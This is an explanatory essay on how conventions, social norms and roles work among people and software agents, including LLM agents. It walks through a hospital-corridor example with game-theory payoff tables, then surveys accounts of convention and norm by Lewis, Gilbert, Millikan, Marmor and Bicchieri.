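# Norms, roles and conventions among social agents, and how a group's values reach its members

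## Norms, conventions, roles and values in one example

Conventions, social norms, roles and values guide agents that live or work together, whether people or computer programs. A convention is a way of doing things that people follow because others do, such as driving on the right. A social norm is a shared rule that can require some sacrifice, such as waiting one's turn in a queue. A role is a position with duties and powers, such as judge. A value is a standard by which people rate outcomes or actions as better or worse. Philosophers and social scientists developed these concepts to explain human societies, and computer scientists have since adopted them to design and study groups of programs.

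Suppose porters, nurses and delivery carts run by software share the corridors of a hospital. Everyone, carts included, keeps to the right. This is a convention, because keeping left would work just as well and nobody loses by keeping right as long as the others do. A courier with clean linen also stops to let an urgent blood sample past. This rule is a social norm, because stopping delays the linen courier, who could often get away with not stopping. The delivery service has three roles. The dispatcher assigns loads and decides which are urgent, couriers carry them, and the inspector checks trip records and may take a cart out of service. A person or a program can hold any of these roles, and the duties stay with the role when the holder changes. The hospital values its patients' privacy, while the firm that owns one of the carts is paid by the trip and values speed. These values conflict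 when the quickest route for a trolley of prescriptions labelled with patients' names runs through a crowded waiting room.

Real hospitals have such carts. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes one where robots took over much of the delivery of infusions from the pharmacy to the wards. St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim brought in 21 transport robots in 2006, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels* (2021). Their makers let them override everyone else's use of the lifts, and one nurse told researchers that she had to get out in the basement with a patient from recovery and wait until the robot had finished. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) describes a Danish hospital basement where painted lanes separated pedestrians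 and cyclists from heavy trucks, but nobody had formally assigned the robots to either lane. The hospital then marked robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots still often drove down the middle of the hallway because they had to steer around people, trucks and boxes. Some porters, who gained nothing from the robots and lost time behind them, switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The study covers only one hospital and 26 interviews, but it shows that marking lanes is not enough to establish a convention.

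The invented hospital raises three questions. The first is how a role brings norms with it. A porter who takes over the dispatcher's desk at noon has new duties, and it is not obvious where they came from. The second is whether it matters if a rule evolved or was chosen. Carts and porters may gradually start keeping right, or a committee may order them to, and the corridor could look the same either way. The third is how a group's values shape what a member does. The hospital's regard for privacy has no effect until a porter or cart takes the longer route.

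### Agents and the games they play

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it perceives and what it pursues. Porters, carts and the hospital as an organisation are all agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which also requires an agent to adapt how it acts to the feedback it gets. A cart that runs a fixed route and only stops for obstacles meets the first definition but not this one. A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, so the whole corridor, including the people in it, is a single system.

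An LLM agent is a program that acts using a large language model (LLM), a model trained to continue text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe such an agent as the model plus a "harness", the code around the model that writes its prompts, processes its answers, calls other software and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The hospital's night dispatcher could be an LLM agent. The harness would pass a ward's request, in ordinary English, to the model and turn the model's answer into an instruction to a cart. In older agents, programmers wrote out the agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that an LLM agent's behaviour comes largely from what the model absorbed in training, which nobody can easily inspect.

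Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a precise way to distinguish keeping right from giving way. Suppose a porter and a cart approach each other in a corridor. Each can keep to its own right or left. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise, they block each other and each gets 0. In each cell of the table, the porter's payoff comes before the cart's.

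| | Cart keeps right | Cart keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| Porter keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Porter keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices where nobody can do better by changing only their own. Here "both right" and "both left" are equilibria, because a party that switched alone would fall from 1 to 0. This is a coordination game, a situation in which each party does best by matching the others and more than one way of matching works. In a third equilibrium, each side picks at random with equal odds. Neither can do better by changing alone, but they block each other half the time and average only 0.5, compared with the 1 they would each get by following a convention.

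People do not always need a convention. Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone observe in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions* that drivers keep strictly to one side of the road, while pedestrians mostly adjust as they go. They suggest that firm rules appear only where adjusting on the spot is too slow or mistakes are too serious. In their experiment, two players repeatedly steered towards one of two prizes, and neither got anything if both went for the same one. With prizes of 1 and 2 cents, players who could see each other move and change course relied on moment-to-moment adjustment. With prizes of 1 and 4 cents, players with the same freedom developed stable arrangements, such as taking turns at the larger prize, and did so more than players who had to commit themselves in advance. The game differs from the corridor example because both players wanted the same prize, whereas people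 passing in the corridor do not compete for a side. Still, people moving a heavy cart that stops slowly probably need a convention more than two nurses on foot do.

Giving way is a different kind of problem. Suppose that over a week the porter and the cart each have one urgent delivery that meets the other's routine one. Getting past at once has a payoff of 3 for whichever is in a hurry, and stopping has a payoff of -1 for the other. Each adopts a policy of either giving way or pressing on.

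| | Cart gives way | Cart presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Porter gives way | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Porter presses on | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the cart does, the porter gains 1 by pressing on (3 rather than 2, or 0 rather than −1), and the same holds for the cart. So the only equilibrium is that both press on and get 0, although each would get 2 if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known mixed-motive game. In such games, what is best for each agent partly conflicts with what is best for all.

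A sanction is any expression of approval or disapproval that makes an action more or less likely, such as a frown or a fine. Sanctions can change the payoffs of the game. Suppose that whoever gives way complains to the inspector about anyone who does not give way in return, and that a complaint lowers the offender's payoff by 2.

| | Cart gives way | Cart presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Porter gives way | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
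| Porter presses on | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now "both give way" is an equilibrium, because a party that switched to pressing on would drop from 2 to 1. Any penalty larger than what a party loses by stopping would have the same effect. "Both press on" is still an equilibrium too, because nobody complains in that case and a courier who alone began to stop would lose by it. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) takes this transformation from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. The porter's best choice now depends on how likely the cart seems to give way. If that probability is p, giving way brings the porter 3p − 1 on average and pressing on brings p, so giving way is better only when p is above one half.

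Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, make that dependence on others central to their definition of social norms. People prefer to follow a norm on condition that they hold certain beliefs about what others do and about what others think they ought to do. An outside penalty is therefore one way of changing the payoffs, and a courier who minds letting colleagues down may not need one. The table also leaves out the effort of complaining. If complaining takes time, a tired porter may let the matter drop, and the penalty is then never applied.

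Mixed-motive games that offer no means of sanction tend to go badly. Anagnou and Salge cite trading firms that race to react to price changes before their rivals. A dedicated cable cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. No firm can punish another for being fast, so the race ends only at the limit of the technology. Pricing algorithms in a simulated market, by contrast, could punish one another with temporary price wars. They learned to hold prices above the competitive level, though the price level varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. This suited the sellers but presumably not their customers, since a norm that helps those who keep it can hurt everyone else. Carts that belonged to rival firms, each paid by the trip, could easily end up like the traders unless someone in the corridor could penalize haste.

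### Why computer scientists borrowed the concepts, and two ways they used them

A designer of a multi-agent system wants agents that decide for themselves and a system that behaves well as a whole. Societies have always had the same problem. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) recounts that when researchers moved from single reasoning agents to groups of agents, they turned to social theory, hoping norms would do for programs what they do for people. Norms are expected to make behaviour more coherent, reduce disagreement and reduce the need for deliberation, benefits that *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) traces to the social scientists Elinor Ostrom and Douglass North. A cart that always keeps right, for example, doesn't have to work out what to do each time it meets another cart. LLM agents have made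 these ideas newly relevant, and Bădică and colleagues warn that many people building such agents are "reinventing the wheel" because they haven't read the older work.

One of the two strands of that older work, research on *normative multi-agent systems*, treats norms as explicit rules, written as obligations, permissions and prohibitions, that the agents reason about. The hospital's cart would store a rule such as "a courier with a routine load must stop for an urgent one", and the penalty for breaking it. It would weigh the penalty against the delay from stopping and might decide to break the rule. On most accounts, a rule is a norm only if the agent can break it. Andrighetto and colleagues compare a ban on riding a train without a ticket with a gate that opens only to a valid ticket. The gate makes the offence impossible, so the traveller has nothing to decide. By the same reasoning,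 a cart whose motor cuts out whenever an urgent load comes near is not following a norm.

Research on *norm emergence* starts with agents that have no rules. The carts might begin by choosing sides at random and then shift towards whichever side had caused fewer blockages. Once enough of them kept right, an observer would say that a norm had emerged. Morris-Martin and colleagues report that the threshold ranges from 35 to 100 per cent of the agents and is usually 90 per cent. They also reasonably ask whether anyone should speak of a norm when the agents have no concept of one and have simply learned which action is rewarded.

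Both strands continue with LLM agents. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) sorts recent work into reasoning with explicit norms and the spontaneous emergence of norms, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a hybrid in which designers supply some initial norms and the agents develop them further. But the older definitions of a norm fit LLM agents badly because, according to Anagnou and Salge, they assume that the experimenter built the mechanism by which norms spread. With an LLM, the experimenter may not know what the mechanism is. Anagnou and Salge propose identifying norms by behaviour alone. A regularity counts as a norm if the agents maintain it by rewarding or punishing one another and if similar groups could have settled on a different one. Researchers can then detect norms in agents whose workings nobody understands, though this test does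 not by itself show whether following a rule requires any sacrifice.

### Two words that authors use differently

The literature has no settled usage for "norm" and "convention". Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, say they treat the two as interchangeable. The robotics paper *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) calls passing on the right a "norm" and, within a few lines, calls keeping to the right of a hallway a "convention". Andrighetto and colleagues mention a custom of calling simple rules of behaviour "conventions" and reserving "norm" for rules that bring sanctions when broken. Morris-Martin and colleagues treat a norm as simply behaviour that is common in a society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*,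 social scientists have blurred the difference partly because they mostly treat norms as external constraints and ask only when people obey them.

This section uses the underlying game to distinguish conventions from social norms. A convention is a regularity that solves a coordination game, so each agent already has an interest in keeping to it once the others do. A social norm is a shared rule for a mixed-motive game, where an agent would gain by breaking it if only the original payoffs counted. Sanctions alone don't distinguish the two, because people also scold those who break conventions. A practice can also change from one to the other. Hawkins and colleagues note that people regard driving on the wrong side of the road as reckless as well as inconvenient. Similarly, suppose a cart saves a few seconds by using the left side of an empty corridor at night and blocks nobody. If the inspector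 still takes it out of service, and the porters agree with that decision, keeping right has begun to work as a social norm.

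## Conventions: patterns followed because others follow them

The American philosopher David Lewis introduced the idea that a convention solves a coordination game in *Convention* (1969). He took the games from the economist Thomas Schelling and the general outlook from David Hume, who had pointed out that two men rowing a boat fall into a common rhythm without promising each other anything. Most philosophers who have written about convention since either use Lewis's definition or begin by criticizing it.

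### Lewis's definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out five clauses and a condition that applies to all of them. For keeping right in the hospital corridor, the clauses are:

1. Everyone keeps right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep right.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. If all but one person keep right, everyone wants that last person to keep right too.
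5. There is an alternative, keeping left, which nobody could combine with keeping right. If all but one person kept left, everyone would want that last person to keep left too.

The further condition is that all this is common knowledge among the people who use the corridor.

Almost everyone has to conform to a convention, so a rule that exists only on paper is not one, and neither were the Danish hospital's robot lanes. Lewis's final definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, has "almost" in every clause because he thought that the everyday idea of a convention is vague and that a definition should be vague in the same way.

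Requiring these expectations rules out coincidence. If each porter kept right just to be near the handrail, without thinking about anyone else, the corridor would be orderly, but there would be no convention. Requiring similar preferences rules out situations where one side's gain is mostly the other's loss. Interests don't have to match exactly. In one of Lewis's examples, two people want to meet but prefer different places. Their payoffs from any one outcome differ by at most 0.5, while payoffs from different outcomes differ by up to 1.5, so meeting matters much more to them than where they meet. Lewis later dropped the requirement of similar preferences.

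The clause about wanting the last person to conform means that a convention has to be more than an equilibrium. Lewis also required that nobody would do better if any one other person changed their choice. Suppose two couriers always press on when they meet, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Their habit is an equilibrium because neither would gain by stopping alone, but it isn't a convention because each would gain if the other stopped.

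A convention must have an alternative that people could have followed instead, a requirement philosophers call arbitrariness. Welsh speakers speak Welsh by convention, because they could have used another language. Lewis notes that no humanly possible language relies on ultrasonic whistles, so Welsh speakers do not avoid them by convention. Eating is not a convention either, because nobody would want to stop eating even if everyone else had.

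Because of this requirement, penalties also do not make giving way a convention. When couriers complain about anyone who fails to return the favour, "both give way" and "both press on" are both equilibria. But a courier who presses on still gets 1 if the other gives way and 0 if the other presses on too, so each prefers the other to give way. Pressing on is therefore not the kind of alternative that Lewis required.

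Common knowledge usually means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lewis required only that everyone have reason to believe it, have reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it, and so on, whether or not anyone works through the series. He thought people rarely form such expectations beyond about the fourth level. The condition excludes some odd cases, such as one where each porter keeps right to avoid blockages but thinks that all the others do so only because a supervisor insists. The five clauses hold in that case, but nobody has reason to believe that they do.

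Lewis's definition of convention may exclude too much. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language still seems as conventional as any other. Burge concluded that a language is arbitrary if its speakers could have learned a different one with about as much effort, whether or not they know this. Revising the definition in this way would also make it easier to apply to machines, since Lewis held that a child who conforms without any reason is not a party to the convention. By that standard, a cart with a fixed instruction to keep right is not a party either, although porters can still rely on it to do so.

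### How a worse convention survives

Suppose that keeping left would be better for everyone, perhaps because the lifts open on that side.

| | Cart keeps left | Cart keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Porter keeps left | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Porter keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the cart's estimate of the probability that the porter will keep left. The cart's expected payoff is 2p if it keeps left and 1 − p if it keeps right, so keeping left is better when 2p > 1 − p, or when p is above one third. With equal payoffs the threshold would be one half, so an agent needs less confidence that others will follow a convention to start following it when that convention is the better one.

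In a corridor where everyone has kept right for years, however, p is close to zero. At p = 0.05, keeping left brings 0.1 and keeping right brings 0.95. Even if every courier knows that keeping left would be better for all, each still does best by keeping right. The first to switch would lose 1 at every meeting. If 30 couriers meet at random, at least ten must already be keeping left before another would gain by joining them.

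The threshold rises when a failed attempt brings a large loss. In one of Lewis's games, two people get 3 each if both choose the first option, and 1 each if both choose the second. If only the first player chooses the first option, both lose 26, and if only the second player does, both get 0. Let p now be the probability that the second player will choose the first option. The first player should choose it only when 3p − 26(1 − p) > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 0.9. Lewis also imagined a millionaire who offers to share his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10. If even one man doesn't, the millionaire keeps whatever he has received, so Lewis would not have sent the money.

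Lewis accepted that a convention can be a poor one. Hunters who go off separately to catch rabbits would eat better if they hunted a stag together, but nobody gains by chasing a stag alone, so he called rabbit-catching a convention. The philosopher Seumas Miller points out that a hunter who is catching rabbits doesn't care whether the others do the same. Rabbit-catching therefore seems not to satisfy Lewis's five clauses as worded, though it does fit his first, rougher definition. The corridor example avoids this problem because a courier who keeps right is blocked whenever someone else does not.

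A pattern can still be a convention when people are penalized for breaking it. Lewis observed that he would drive on the left if everyone else did, regardless of the highway patrol. So an inspector who penalizes carts for keeping left doesn't make keeping right any less conventional, unless drivers would rather be in everyone's way than be penalized.

### Conventions without agreement

Lewis developed the definition partly to answer W. V. Quine, his doctoral supervisor. Quine argued that conventions are agreements and that people need a language to agree on anything, so the first language cannot have rested on convention. Bertrand Russell had already mocked the idea of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to decide what to call a cow.

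Lewis argued that people solve a coordination problem when their expectations fit together, and that conventions therefore do not require agreement. An agreement can produce such expectations, but people can also follow precedent or, where there is none, choose whatever stands out. Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York if the two could not communicate, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station.

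A real example comes from Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to go dead without warning after three minutes. The two people could reconnect only if one rang back while the other waited, and over time the original caller became the one who rang back. It could instead have been the person who had received the call, or the older of the two. Newcomers learned the practice from others or through experience, and it lasted about ten years, until the cut-offs ended.

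A language can rest on convention in the same way. In Lewis's account, a population speaks Welsh if its members have a convention of trying to be truthful in Welsh, when they could instead be truthful in another language. In 1975 he extended the definition from actions to beliefs, because a listener's part in the convention is to trust what speakers say, and trusting is not an action. Critics reply that truthfulness doesn't sustain itself as driving on the right does. Almost everyone wants to avoid a crash, but people often want to deceive, and a liar benefits from others' truthfulness.

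Agreement isn't enough to make a convention either. Lewis described four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood, until they agree that each will always go in a different direction. At first, each may keep to the arrangement only because he promised. Years later they have forgotten the promise, and a newcomer who never made it has replaced one of them. Each still goes his own way because the others cover the rest of the ground, and the arrangement has only now become a convention. A hospital committee's order to keep right may start a convention, but couriers who keep right purely out of obedience are not yet following one. A strong enough promise can even remove the coordination problem, because if one camper will go north whatever the others do, the others no longer have to guess where he will go.

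### Joint acceptance

Some conventions seem to survive without much conformity. In Margaret Gilbert's example, a social circle has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although few members still send them. People in the circle would also say that one *ought* to send a note, but Lewis's definition of convention contains no "ought".

Gilbert defines a convention as a principle of action that the members of a group jointly accept. Each has openly shown a willingness to accept and promote it, and this is common knowledge among them. Two friends travelling together are jointly committed to keeping track of each other, while two strangers who share a seat on a train are not. Gilbert holds in *Social Convention Revisited* (2008) that the parties to a convention owe one another conformity. If porters have a convention of keeping right, one could rebuke a colleague who kept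 left for failing to do something owed, as well as for being a nuisance.

Lewis had anticipated part of this. Anyone who breaks a convention goes against their own preferences and everyone else's, so others are likely to reproach or distrust them. Gilbert replies that even if conventions tend to become norms, this does not make the "ought" essential to them. A group could have a convention of Lewis's kind without anyone thinking of it as a norm.

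The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor objects that defining conventions by joint acceptance includes too many rules. Nurses could jointly accept a rule to wash their hands between patients, but this is not a convention, because no other rule would serve the same purpose. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Social Conventions*, Marmor considers arbitrariness the essential feature of all conventions.

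Marmor also argues that Gilbert failed to show that conventions need not be arbitrary, because she misunderstood arbitrariness. "Arbitrary" can mean that people hardly care which option they end up with, and Gilbert notes that Lewis encouraged this reading by repeatedly writing that the choice "matters little". It can also mean only that another option would have worked. With payoffs of 2 and 1, nobody in the corridor is indifferent between left and right, but keeping right is still arbitrary in the second sense. So showing that people care which convention they have does not show that the convention isn't arbitrary.

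Gilbert now describes the two accounts as "not incompatible", since each may describe something real. Couriers in the corridor who simply predict one another have a convention in Lewis's sense, while couriers who would feel wronged by a colleague who kept to the left probably have one in Gilbert's.

### Precedent

Ruth Millikan's *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998) defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce partly because of precedent, and not just because it works better than the alternatives. Conventions in this sense require neither reasoning nor commitment. Reproducing a pattern means copying it so that a different original would have led to a different copy. Eating with chopsticks instead of forks is a convention. Children learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water, but this isn't a convention, since the trick spreads because it works.

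Millikan's account can count thank-you notes as a convention even if most people have stopped writing them, because a few still copy the practice. It also covers people who follow a custom from habit or lack of imagination. But it makes the boundary of convention harder to draw. Drivers keep right because they want to avoid a crash and because they know from experience where the other cars will be, so usefulness and precedent both explain what they do.

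Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, turn Millikan's idea into a test. They model a person as something like an LLM agent, which remembers past events and acts by continuing the pattern it finds in them. To find out whether an agent is sensitive to convention, an experimenter edits its memory. For example, a cart might remember 40 encounters in which people kept right. The experimenter rewrites some or all of these memories so that people kept left, and checks which side the cart chooses. The cart is sensitive to convention if rewriting all of them makes it less likely to keep right and more likely to keep left. A stricter version also requires the chance of keeping left to rise steadily as the experimenter rewrites more memories.

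The test needs no payoffs and no beliefs about other people's beliefs. It is also practical for LLM agents, because researchers can edit their memories, which they can't do with people. But it could mislead in both directions. A model that learned in training that people keep right might still keep right after the edit, even though it learned to do so from precedent. And an agent whose memories showed everyone tapping stuck jars with a spoon would probably start tapping too, so passing the test doesn't show that the original behaviour was arbitrary.

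Simple copying and Lewis's account sometimes predict different behaviour. Suppose 40 per cent of the people whom a cart meets keep left, and the payoffs are again 2 if both keep left and 1 if both keep right. On Lewis's account, the cart should keep left, which brings 0.8 on average against 0.6 for keeping right. A cart that copied whatever it had seen most often would keep right. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour but argue that pattern completion can explain those effects too, so a cart that kept left would refute only the crudest version of their theory.

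### Hard cases

Tooth-brushing is widespread, and most people learned it from their parents. It is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because people would still want to brush if nobody else did. It isn't one in Millikan's sense either, as long as it spreads because it keeps teeth healthy. But a family that jointly accepted a rule about brushing before bed would have a convention in Gilbert's sense.

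The accounts disagree about whether fashions are conventions. Wayne Davis argues that fashions don't solve coordination problems, because people do not usually care how others dress. Lewis thought that whether a style of dress at a party is a convention depends on what the guests want. It is a convention if they all want to dress like the majority and want everyone else to do so too, but not if many of them are hoping for a few badly dressed people to sneer at, even if everyone turns up in the same clothes. Lewis expected some readers to find this odd and said he was analysing only his own concept of convention. Millikan's account seems to fit fashion better, since people can copy a style without minding who else wears it.

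The rules of chess pose a deeper problem for Lewis's theory. Two players have to use the same rules, as they would in a coordination problem, but these rules create the activity and its aims, so they can't be a solution to a problem that people already had. Marmor points out that drivers wanted to avoid collisions before there was any rule about sides of the road, whereas nobody could want to checkmate an opponent before chess existed. He calls the rules of chess constitutive conventions and treats them as a second kind alongside Lewis's. This seems a fair limit on Lewis's theory, though it doesn't affect his account of the corridor.

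*Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions too, by coordinating with past and future selves. In one example, Kate has to take a pill well before breakfast and often takes it when she wakes during the night. By morning she can't remember whether she took it, so she starts tipping the bottle over to signal that she has. The earlier Kate knows whether she took the pill, but the later Kate sees only the bottle. Both want the later Kate to act correctly, and an upright bottle could just as well have meant "taken". In another example, Ryan can feed his chickens through the front or the back door of their coop. In winter he always uses the front, to keep one path through the snow trodden down.

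Marmor had denied that such conventions are possible. He argued that coordination problems arise because people don't know what others will do, and that nobody is ignorant of their own past behaviour in that way. Kate is a good counterexample, because she doesn't know what she did at three in the morning. Lewis remarked in 1975 that one might treat such a case as a convention among "different time-slices of the same man", though he apparently did not mean this literally. Gilbert allows that someone can adopt a private convention about the meaning of a word, as in a diary, but her account of social convention requires a group.

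Ryan's case is weaker. Once he has trodden the front path, it is easier to use, and he could choose it each morning without expecting anything about what he will do on other days. Kate's signal, by contrast, works only if both selves read it the same way. *Convention for One* concedes that some of its examples are borderline, and that it has no decisive answer to someone who holds that conventions are social by definition. It also notes that personal conventions are usually easier to change. Kate could reverse the meaning of the bottle tomorrow, while a courier who switched sides alone would block the corridor.

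## Social norms: rules that can cost those who follow them

Self-interest is enough to sustain a convention, but it can give people a reason to break a social norm. A courier who refuses to stop for an urgent blood sample, for example, arrives earlier. People often stop anyway, and Cristina Bicchieri developed her account of social norms largely to explain why. She sets it out in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book on norms.

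### A preference that depends on other people

Bicchieri starts with a rule for some type of mixed-motive game, such as "stop for an urgent load". The rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
2. They prefer to follow it, provided that they hold two beliefs. One is an empirical expectation, that enough other people follow the rule. The other is a normative expectation, that enough people think they ought to follow it. Some people also have to believe that those others may reward or punish them.

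Each person has their own threshold for how much compliance by others is "enough". Their belief that compliance has passed this threshold is what counts. A small group may need almost everyone to comply, while a new norm may survive a lot of cheating.

On this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it. Suppose every courier is willing to stop for urgent loads as long as the others do, but each believes that the others no longer stop. The norm exists because the couriers have these conditional preferences, but none of them acts on it. Bicchieri holds that a convention, by contrast, can't exist unless people follow it.

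People respond to normative expectations because they fear punishment, want to please others, or think the expectations are reasonable. Those who think the expectations are reasonable are the most likely to comply when nobody is watching. Someone who accepts an expectation as legitimate also accepts that others may object when they fail to meet it. Bicchieri thinks guilt and resentment depend on this acceptance. For example, it makes sense to resent a seller who knew that a computer was faulty, but not the computer itself.

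Following a norm also differs from being kind, and Bicchieri suggests an experiment to separate the two. The experimenter would tell people who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma whenever they expect the other player to that this time the other player must do the opposite of whatever they do. They could then only exploit the other player or be exploited. A benevolent person should accept being exploited if they would lose little by it, but someone who was merely following a norm of cooperation would have no reason to.

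Few people think this through before they act, and Bicchieri doesn't claim that they do. She treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that may become visible only when something goes wrong. A person who tells the truth out of habit might discover, after spending time among habitual liars, that their honesty had depended on other people's. Her definition is meant to predict such changes in behavior, even if the person could not.

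### The formula, and a worked example

Bicchieri also expresses the account as a utility function, a formula for how much a player values an outcome. Bicchieri and Sontuoso write it as follows, where the first maximum is over all s₋ⱼ in L₋ⱼ and the second is over all m other than j:

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ · max max { πₘ(Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − πₘ(s), 0 }

- Uᵢ(s) is player i's utility when the players' choices are s, and πᵢ(s) is i's material payoff, such as money or time.
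- kᵢ is the weight that player i gives to the norm. It is zero or more.
- j is the player who breaks the norm, who may be i or someone else, and s₋ⱼ stands for the choices of everyone except j.
- Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is what the norm tells j to do, given those choices. L₋ⱼ is the set of cases in which the norm tells j to do anything at all.
- m is any player other than j, and πₘ is that player's material payoff. The expression in braces compares what m would have received if j had complied with what m actually receives. The zero means that a violation which costs m nothing doesn't count.

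A player's utility is their material payoff minus k times the largest loss that the violation causes anyone. With two players and one norm, there is only one possible loss, so the two maxima make no difference.

Consider a prisoner's dilemma with material payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Self cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Self defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

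Suppose the norm tells each player to cooperate if the other does. If Self defects against a cooperator, the other player loses 2, getting 0 instead of 2, so Self's utility is 3 − 2k. Self would have got 2 by cooperating. A player who expects cooperation therefore complies when 2 > 3 − 2k, or k > 1/2.

If the other player defects, Self does better by defecting too. Cooperating would make Self the victim, with a material payoff of 0 and a further deduction of 2k for the loss. If both defect, neither has broken the norm, because it asks nobody to cooperate with a defector, and each gets 1. Since 1 is greater than −2k for any k, no weight on the norm makes it worth cooperating alone. With k = 1 for both players, the utilities are:

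| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Self cooperates | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Self defects | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria, so the norm has turned a mixed-motive game into a coordination game without anyone imposing a penalty. This happens only if both players have a k above one half. If one doesn't, that player always defects, and the other's best reply is to defect too.

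Usually players can't be sure what the other will do. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, the formula implies that Self should cooperate when p is above 1/2 + 1/(4k). The threshold is three quarters for k = 1 and five eighths for k = 2. It never falls below one half, because a player who cares more about the norm also minds more about being cheated. In Bicchieri's own example, the payoffs are 4, 2, 1 and 0, and k is 2. She writes that any probability above one half is enough, but her formula gives a threshold of five sevenths. Her main point stands, but cooperation is more fragile than she suggests.

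When people play such games repeatedly in experiments, cooperation typically starts high and then drops steeply once some players defect, as one would expect if the others were revising p downwards. The formula itself doesn't include beliefs, however, and a k above one half only restates that someone cares about the norm. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a later version that includes expectations directly. In it, the norm has no effect on a player who doesn't believe that all the others will follow some rule.

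### When the two expectations conflict

People usually approve of what they do, so ordinary observation rarely shows whether someone is influenced more by what they expect others to do or by what they expect others to approve of. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, separated these two expectations using the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. They gave the dictators information about an earlier session. One group learned that most people had been generous, and another that most had been selfish. A third group learned that most people had said one *ought* to be generous, and a fourth that most had said one ought to be selfish. The remaining groups received both kinds of information.

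Messages about what others had done and messages about what others thought right both affected what dictators expected and how much they gave, as long as the messages didn't conflict. When one message pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the message about what others had done made a difference. Dictators' beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect on their choices once the researchers controlled for their beliefs about what others did.

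This supports Bicchieri's claim that normative expectations are not enough by themselves. A city where officials openly take bribes is unlikely to change much by announcing that most residents disapprove. But the result fits poorly with her claim that expectations about what others do are not enough either. If people need both, a dictator who hears that most people gave generously but thought one should be selfish has no norm-based reason to be generous. Yet dictators followed the report of what people did. Perhaps they were imitating others rather than following a social norm, or perhaps they didn't believe that people who gave generously really favoured selfishness.

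### Sanctions, accountability and conventions of punishment

An older approach defines norms without these expectations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held that a norm exists when people regularly act in a certain way and others punish those who don't. The sociologist James Coleman similarly identified a norm with a set of sanctions that direct behaviour. Evidence from Reuben and Riedl suggests that sanctions matter. When they had groups contribute to a common fund, contributions in every group fell towards zero unless members could punish one another. With punishment, a significant share of groups followed the rule that everyone should contribute as much as possible.

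Sanctions are harder to identify than this approach suggests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only way to punish someone who defects is to defect in return, so an observer who sees a defection can't tell whether it is an offence or a penalty. Punishing also leaves the punisher worse off, which raises the question of who punishes those who don't punish. Finally, a theory based only on penalties can't distinguish following a norm from prudence. A bather who keeps a swimsuit on at a public beach purely to avoid a fine is being prudent, and would keep it on whatever other bathers did.

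Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood instead hold that norms make people accountable to one another. In their 2013 account, which the encyclopedia summarizes, a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members have attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know this. The attitudes can be judgements, emotions or expectations. On this account, a courier who delays a blood sample is accountable for the delay even if nobody reports it. Accountability also gives actions a social meaning, so stopping for the sample can express respect for colleagues as well as save time.

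Leibo and colleagues treat sanctions differently. They call behaviour normative if a widely shared convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. They use "convention" in Millikan's sense, which rests on precedent. A large population of mostly strangers must share the convention, so one family's rule about birthdays is not a norm. Gossip about an absent person can be a sanction. A sanction's main effect may be on onlookers, who learn what is acceptable without being rewarded or punished themselves.

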